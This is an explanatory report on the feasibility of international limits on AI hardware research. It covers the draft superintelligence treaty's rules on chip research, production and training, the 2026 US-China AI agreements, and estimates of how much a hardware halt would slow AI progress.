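# Feasibility of International Limits on AI Hardware Research under Military Funding and State Rivalry

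## What would it mean to restrain AI hardware research?

AI hardware research is work to make the chips used for artificial intelligence faster, cheaper or more efficient. It includes studying new materials, fabrication methods and circuit designs. Producing more of the chips that companies already know how to make is a separate activity, and a limit on one need not affect the other.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, or for running trained models. It usually has high-speed memory attached. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images on screens. AI researchers took up GPUs for training around 2010 to 2012. Compute is the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available.

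Compute governance means steering AI by tracking or limiting chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than published data or algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and very few companies can make advanced ones. Most such measures concern who has chips and what they do with them. A limit on hardware research would go further by restricting how much chips improve.

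### From transistor to data centre

The B200, a processor from the American company Nvidia, illustrates the stages. The first is device physics. Chips are built from transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and physicists and materials scientists in universities and company laboratories look for ways to make them smaller or from materials other than silicon. For decades a chip cost about the same to make however many transistors it held, so each doubling roughly halved the price of a transistor. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), that decline, the substance of "Moore's law", levelled off around 2012. Engineers now seek gains in design, materials and the way chips fit together, so a halt aimed only at smaller transistors would miss much of the progress.

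Process engineers turn a laboratory transistor into a recipe that a factory can repeat billions of times. The central step is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light prints the coarser patterns, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. The industry calls each generation of recipe a process node and names it in nanometres, but as Sastry and colleagues explain, the number no longer corresponds to the size of anything on the chip. Treaty drafters still have to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines "advanced" chips as those from the 28-nanometre node or better.

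Nvidia itself designs circuits. Its engineers decide how billions of transistors connect and test the design before a factory makes anything. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018) calls companies that only design chips "fabless". Design accounts for about half of the value added in the supply chain, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. It needs little physical equipment, but developing a new chip can cost more than $100 million and take over two years. Neuromorphic chips differ from the B200 mainly in their design. Their designers model them on the brain, typically placing memory beside processing and having the chip compute only when signals arrive.

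The finished design goes to a chip factory, called a foundry or fab, which often makes chips designed by other companies. Nvidia relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. A modern fab costs billions of dollars, takes several years to build, and employs many trained engineers. The air in its clean rooms holds a thousandth of the particles found in a hospital operating theatre.

Other firms make the memory, because processors and memory need manufacturing processes too different to share one piece of silicon. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with wires running vertically through it. Without HBM, the processor would sit idle for lack of data. SK Hynix of South Korea was at first the only producer, and there are still very few.

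Packaging companies then join the processor and the memory stacks by setting them side by side on an interposer, a base layer with very dense wiring, and test the result. Packaging capacity is scarce enough that Nvidia pays to have more built. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reported that Nvidia had made billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. The extra supply is due from 2027 through 2028.

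The finished chips are installed in data centres. Nvidia's NVL72 system puts 72 B200s in one rack, which gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, roughly the average electricity use of 120 American homes. Air cooling cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through cooling plates. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The developers of the best-known models often rent their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

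### How to count compute

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert quantities of them into H100-equivalents, each matching the performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. These conversions use the chips' specifications, and actual performance can differ.

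The computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP, is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the running time in seconds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 16 TPUv7s instead of the H100s, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten and a half months. Hardware research produces speedups like this, so a rule that counts chips without regard to their speed becomes less effective as those speedups accumulate.

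At the other end of the scale, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). On the same assumptions, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly ten minutes if they could all work on a single job.

### Four kinds of restraint

A **halt on research** would stop work on better chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components, and the design of chips with higher performance or efficiency. A halt would affect laboratories, process engineers, chip designers, and anyone improving memory or packaging. Production would continue, so the stock of chips with existing designs would keep growing. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Part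 of that increase came from newer and faster designs, so the stock would have grown less if fabs had made only older ones.

A **cap on production** would limit how many chips fabs make. Under the same draft, an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China could set a yearly ceiling. The aim is to keep any member from building up capacity and so shortening its breakout time, the time it would need to build a prohibited capability after deciding to break the agreement. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026) goes further and calls for a complete stop to making and selling new AI chips for data centres that train models. A cap would not affect chips already installed, and researchers could keep developing better designs to produce once it ends.

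An export control is a **limit on who may buy**. Examples include the American restrictions on AI chips for China, in place since October 2022, and the draft treaty's rule that members may normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Approved buyers can still buy as many chips as they can pay for, and suppliers can still improve the chips. A buyer who cannot get a chip may also be able to rent time on one through a cloud company, unless another rule prevents it.

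A **limit on use** would forbid certain calculations, whoever owns the hardware. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it imposes duties such as risk assessment above that level rather than a ban. Chips can keep improving and multiplying while a limit on use is in force. Critics of pauses call the result an overhang, meaning that developers can suddenly apply far more compute once the limit ends. A reader commenting on the forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined a three-year pause on training in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics card, each four times better than the last, so that the same money bought 64 times as much compute at the end. The two actual cards behind the fourfold figure came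 out two years apart, not one, but slower improvement would also produce an overhang.

### Why people want such limits, and why others oppose them

Most people who propose a halt fear what more capable AI could do. Scher and colleagues want to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They worry about chip research mainly because it could undermine the rest of their treaty. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could bypass the few factories that inspectors can watch. They expect some support from people who worry more about mass unemployment, misuse or war.

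Knaan Harpaz argues that only the supply of hardware can still be controlled. Openly published models trail the best private ones by a few months to a year and a half, so others can soon run a comparable model without the precautions the leading companies take.

Advocates of restraint admit that it would have large drawbacks. Knaan Harpaz estimates that a production halt would cost trillions of dollars and accepts that it would disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other science that uses the same chips. The treaty draft acknowledges that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that specialised hardware is the only known way to get more computation per dollar and per watt. A freeze on research would therefore hold back electricity savings as well as gains in speed.

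Other opponents doubt that restraint would make anyone safer. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that research on making AI follow human intentions went badly when researchers had only theory to work with, and that a pause would put them back in that position. This objection is stronger against a ban on training new models than against a halt on chip research, since developers could keep training on existing hardware during a halt. Sastry and colleagues, who favour some compute governance, warn that careless versions threaten privacy and concentrate power.

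### Three meanings of feasibility

People who call a limit on hardware "feasible" or "infeasible" may be answering any of three questions.

The feasibility of a limit on AI hardware research depends on three questions. The first is the technical question of whether AI progress would slow enough to matter if everyone obeyed the limit. It might not, because better algorithms can make up for worse chips. The second is whether states and firms would accept the limit, given what they would lose and what they suspect of their rivals. The third is whether others would detect a breach. This is the subject of verification, the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the rules.

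A measure can be relatively easy to verify but expensive to adopt. A fab is an enormous and expensive building, so other states would have a fair chance of noticing one that ignored a production cap, but the cap would cost chipmakers sales from its first day. A ban on circuit design would be harder to verify, because design requires little more than people and software, and a team could do it in an ordinary office.

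Engineers use the word "feasible" more narrowly still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on how close each is to working hardware. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip, are the least mature. This finding helps in judging whether breaches would be detected, but not whether governments would sign. Scher and colleagues believe their own draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

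## What limits have been proposed, and which have governments accepted?

The most detailed proposal for limiting research on AI chips is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. No government has adopted it. The agreements the United States and China reached in 2026 cover talks, warnings about incidents and the military use of AI. Neither government announced any limit on chip research.

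The draft's fifteen articles, each with a commentary, cover AI training and research, and the location, production and use of chips. Any state could join. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose detailed rules. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could veto its decisions. If a state set out to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI facilities. Scher and colleagues say many of their numbers are guesses that would need further study.

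### Article VIII: research on better chips

Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research. Two concern software: better ways to train general-purpose AI, and ways to train it outside monitored facilities. The two hardware entries are "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips".

A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor **controlled** research and let the division review it, but the work could continue. They would have to stop **prohibited** research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, even if the laboratory was in another country.

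For example, engineers at a memory company who want to stack more layers in high-bandwidth memory would face restrictions, because memory is a component of an AI chip. If the division classed their work as controlled, they could continue while a national agency monitored them and the division read their results. If the division classed it as prohibited, the company would have to end the project and no university could teach the method.

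Scher and colleagues do not specify which hardware projects belong in which class. In their commentary, they describe the article as a ban on research into better AI chips, but the legal text is looser. It would let the division class all such work as controlled and allow it to continue under observation. Two governments could therefore sign the draft and still disagree about whether it required them to stop this research.

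The director-general of the technical body could also change the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, which at first would require the support of both the United States and China.

Some hardware research seems to fall outside Article VIII. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, but the article's hardware entries mention only chips and their components, so engineers could apparently keep improving the links that let many chips work on one training run. The draft also counts a processor as an AI chip only if it is made on the 28-nanometre process node or a more advanced one. A neuromorphic chip made on an older process would not count, however well it ran AI models. The division could close such gaps later,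 but only by restricting more research than the states originally agreed to.

### Article VI: making chips

Under Article VI, factories would continue to make AI chips. Inspectors would track the chips from the making of processors and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

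The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips. A member could normally buy chips from another member, but the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to each sale of manufacturing equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. They worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then leave.

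The Executive Council could also cap total yearly production. The draft gives no figure, but describes a level that would replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". Even a loose reading of that phrase implies a steep cut. If chips last five years, replacing them takes yearly production equal to about a fifth of the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which would mean that companies added about twice as much computing power as existed at the start of the year. On these figures, a cap at replacement level would have cut that year's production by about nine-tenths. Since council decisions require consensus, either the United States or China could block any cap.

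Taiwan is a difficulty for Article VI because its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would probably object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### Limits on training

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Developers could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

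A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they could still forbid the large training runs that would make the models much more capable.

Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling slightly below the compute used to train some of the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They wanted a margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute.

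The training limits also explain why the draft restricts chip research, since better hardware would make violations harder to find. Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The draft measures clusters by performance, so faster chips would not loosen this rule. Four chips that each ran four times as fast as an H100 would reach the limit, but if they were efficient, they would be easier to hide than 16 H100s.

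### The broader draft published with the book

An earlier version of the treaty appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The research rules in Article VIII of that version use the labels "Controlled" and "Banned" and cover much more AI software than the later version does.

The book's version restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, in which computers learn from data. Scher and colleagues narrowed the first category to improvements that would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed. They dropped the blanket restriction on other kinds of AI but would let the technical body add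 particular ones later. They also exempted specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

The wording of the two hardware entries is identical in both versions, but Scher and colleagues added an opening sentence that limits the whole article to research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. A company designing a more efficient chip for hearing aids could cite that sentence to claim an exemption, but one designing a better data-centre processor could not.

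### Milder and harsher options

Other limits would leave more of the industry alone, or less. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes limiting how tightly manufacturers pack transistors. At the other extreme, Knaan Harpaz would end the production of AI chips for data centres that train models. The options differ in what they leave legal:

| Option | Research on better chips | Production of AI chips | Large training runs |
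|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on transistor density (Burns) | Legal, but makers could not use denser circuits | Legal below the ceiling | Legal |
| Compute cap alone | Legal | Legal | Banned above a threshold |
| Production cap alone | Legal | Limited each year | Legal |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Controlled or prohibited | Tracked, possibly capped | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| End to production | Legal unless another rule forbids it | Banned | Possible on existing chips unless another rule forbids it |

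Burns is concerned with energy use rather than extinction. Tightly packed transistors concentrate heat, and the industry has responded with fans, copper pipes, thermal paste and liquid cooling instead of questioning whether to pack them so tightly. He wants governments to decide how much computation society needs and set the limit accordingly. He hopes European rules on disclosing the energy use of AI models will lead to binding limits over the next decade.

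One difficulty with Burns's ceiling on chip density is that denser chips have also been more energy-efficient. He cites figures showing that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, and about every 2.3 years from 2008 to 2023. He considers this a side effect of the drive for density and believes that engineers who aimed directly at saving energy would have found other designs. If he is wrong, the ceiling would sacrifice some of the energy savings he wants. It might also have little effect on AI, because GPUs, by his account, were much less densely packed than ordinary processors, and chip designers now make progress in many ways besides shrinking transistors. He does not propose a figure for the ceiling.

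Governments could also limit the performance of chips in use without restricting research. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict a chip's speed, its numerical precision or the capacity of its connections. Training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. An operator with slow cables could therefore serve customers but not easily train a new model. To enforce this limit, inspectors would need to be able to check the cables.

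A compute cap alone would leave chipmakers and researchers unrestricted, but it would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, until even home computers became a concern. This is a good reason to restrict research on algorithms but a weaker one to restrict research on chips, because a FLOP limit counts the same number of operations whichever chip performs them.

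The effect of a production cap alone on chip research would depend on the unit of measurement. If the cap counted chips, manufacturers could meet it while making each chip faster. If it counted H100-equivalents, faster chips would use up more of the allowance, so companies would have less reason to fund research into speed. They would still want chips that cost less to make or use less power. The draft refers only to total annual production and does not specify a unit.

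Scher and colleagues considered ending AI chip production completely but decided against it for two reasons, which their notes and *If Anyone Builds It* give in the same words. The world would lose the benefits new chips could bring to permitted uses of AI, and inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

The main argument for a production ban is that a state leaving the agreement with its chips and factories intact might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members had dismantled both, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They still prefer to let production continue, because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use. But they say their draft may not strike the best balance, and they would consider a production ban if tracking chips or preventing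 smuggling proved impossible. A later section covers how well verification works.

### Objections to the draft

The most obvious objection is economic cost. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, but they respond that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to avoid dangers hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The comparison will persuade people who accept such estimates, but someone who puts the danger at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the draft agreement.

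To limit disruption, the proposal would also let companies keep running existing models, and its authors hope that the research restrictions would do almost no damage outside AI. That is unlikely for fabrication research, because factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips. Inspectors can tell the finished chips apart by their memory and circuitry, but an engineer who improves a shared process improves both kinds. A strict reading of Article VIII would therefore slow progress in phones and laptops too, while a lenient one would let much AI-relevant fabrication research continue.

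Others object that governments could misuse the powers the draft gives them to locate chips, monitor training runs and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but argue that the present course is worse. If a company learned to control a superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would hold unmatched power, with little public oversight. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers and transparency.

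Governments do not necessarily use such powers well, and the draft also concentrates authority in its Executive Council, which could amend the agreement by consensus. Other states could suggest changes but not vote on them. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. By joining, South Korea or the Netherlands would let the United States and China write the rules for an industry on which their economies depend.

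Critics also say the draft lacks an exit plan. It has no end date. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with years of success in making AI follow human intentions, an expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They believe a five-year pause might be too short, and that a long agreement which states can end early is safer than a short one they must extend. Members would hold a review conference every three years.

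This only partly answers the complaint, because the draft does not specify how many years of success would be enough or who would certify the consensus. The council would have to agree before lifting any restrictions, so either founding member could keep them in place. Some critics would rather let AI advance slowly under supervision and use increasingly capable models to help with safety research. Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the hardest problems or might not be trustworthy. Neither side gives a separate condition for resuming chip research. Under the draft, that research could remain restricted for as long as inspectors still needed to find hidden clusters.

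### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. The two governments began to talk more in 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists assessing a summit that May saw some promise, though uncertain, in its new channels for consultation.

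During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet for another exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

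The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks are about the artificial superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear. The Chinese government did not use the term in its own announcements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua also uses "AI" throughout its report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This disagreement over terms suggests that the two sides will also need some work to agree on a definition of an "AI-relevant chip".

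The United States and China have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would lead either side to use the channel, or what that side would then tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

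The American government also set a limit on where the talks could lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios's position rules out arrangements like an executive council with power over chip factories.

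In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the US-China AI dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The second version would not rule out automated decisions in smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

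The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI. Either country could comply with it while developing faster chips for its military. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Those rules limit who may use the chips but leave American companies free to improve them.

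Scher and colleagues sketched one hypothetical route to their full treaty, and these agreements resemble its early steps. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes. In the second, senior officials would set up secure channels. These two stages also include steps that neither government has announced, such as disclosing where data centres are and what hardware they contain, and warning each other before very large training runs. Negotiations over chip production and research would begin only in the third stage.

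### Other declarations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set out in those frameworks. The commitments concern AI models and place no limit on chip research. Such a limit would have little effect without the United States and China, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

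In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It encourages countries to cooperate on safeguards, but it is not binding and does not restrict work on chips.

Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published smaller versions first and released the full model that November. The decision delayed one developer's product and did not involve chipmakers.

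Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne listed two unfinished trade issues, cuts to import duties and the future of a tariff truce.

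## How much would a halt on hardware research slow AI?

Nothing that governments have agreed so far would slow chip research. A halt would slow AI only to the extent that AI progress comes from better chips, and much of it comes from larger budgets and better methods. Researchers combine the three in a quantity they call effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

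Spending is what a developer pays for computation. FLOP per dollar is the amount of computation each dollar buys, and hardware research raises it. Algorithmic efficiency improves with better training methods and data. If a developer can reach a given capability with a third of the computation it needed a year earlier, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled, which has the same effect as tripling its number of chips.

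Suppose that spending stays constant, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, and a hundredfold gain takes about 3.2 years (log 100 / log 4.2). If hardware stops improving, only the factor of 3 from algorithms remains, and the same gain takes about 4.2 years. The halt would therefore delay the first hundredfold gain by about a year, and each further hundredfold gain would add about another year of delay.

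### Measured rates of progress

Hardware has recently improved a little faster than in that example. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a margin of error from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Growth has been slower over the longer term. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is about 30% a year.

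Chip prices could still fall during a halt on research, because most spending goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion. If every buyer could get chips at that price, performance per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.6 without any new design, equal to more than two years' progress at the recent rate. The real gain would be smaller, because Epoch AI priced Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

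The rate for algorithms is much less certain. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 models. Anson Ho, who worked on that study, now guesses that the rate is about 10 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50, and suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate for the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Such a rate may overstate progress at the frontier because developers can catch up by, for example, training a small model on the output of a larger one, which does not help whoever has the largest model.

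With hardware improving 1.49 times a year, the calculation gives these results:

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly gain in algorithms | Time to a hundredfold gain, chips improving | Time to a hundredfold gain, chips frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2× | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 29 months |
| None | 3× | 3.1 years | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| None | 10× | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 4 months |
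| 1.7× | 3× | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 7 months |
| 3.5× | 3× | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 3 months |
| 3.5× | 10× | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 2 months |

The rows with 3.5-fold growth in spending are closest to present conditions, because the cost of training leading models has been rising at about that rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. While budgets grow this fast, developers can make up for the lack of better chips by buying more of the existing ones, so a halt would delay them by only a few months.

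They cannot do this indefinitely. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's total AI compute and may hold a much larger share of it within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on total chip output, so a halt would matter more. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Dividing that by the 1.49 that comes from better chips leaves 1.7, which is the basis for the fourth row. Combining a halt with a production cap at replacement level would hold total compute constant, as in the first three rows.

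A halt would also let developers use old chips for longer. Epoch AI found that a leading chip is typically used to train frontier models for about 3.9 years after its release, by which time newer chips offer more computation per dollar and per watt. If no better chips appeared, developers could keep using their old chips until they wore out, while adding more to their stock.

### Do better algorithms depend on better chips?

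The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate during a halt. Their improvement might slow, because researchers find and test new methods by running experiments on chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this dependence with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

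Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ represents how much extra compute helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of experimental compute also halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

The three researchers measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, if compute growth slows by some fraction, time horizon growth slows by the same fraction. Compute grows about 5.2-fold a year because spending grows 3.5-fold and hardware improves 1.49-fold. Without the hardware gains, the growth rate (in logarithms) falls by about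 a quarter, and the doubling time lengthens from seven months to about nine. If leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as world chip output, a halt would cut its growth rate by 44%. If spending were constant and chips stopped improving, experimental compute would not grow and algorithmic progress would gradually fade, so the first three rows of the table would understate the delay.

Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which slow towards the end of the decade. They forecast that AI able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They assumed that chips would keep improving at the past rate, so a hardware halt would add to that delay.

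To test the model, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the result decisive. The test supports the link between training compute and capability. The forecasts also depend on the assumption that a shortage of experimental compute is what limits algorithmic progress, and the test does not show this.

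Some algorithmic gains also increase with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Part of measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from using the same algorithms with more compute, and that part would slow if growth in compute slowed. The experiments were very small, using at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

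The best evidence that algorithms could keep improving comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, all in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Developing the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. ZeRO, a technique for training a model across many chips, took almost no computation to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

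Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under each of two compute caps. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half, as would a cap on total operations set at the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A halt on hardware research would be much milder than either cap, because researchers would keep the chips they had and could buy more of the same kind.

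The count may understate how much compute innovation takes. Barnett could include only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing at larger scale. He also had no access to the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. The 36 innovations also vary in value. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

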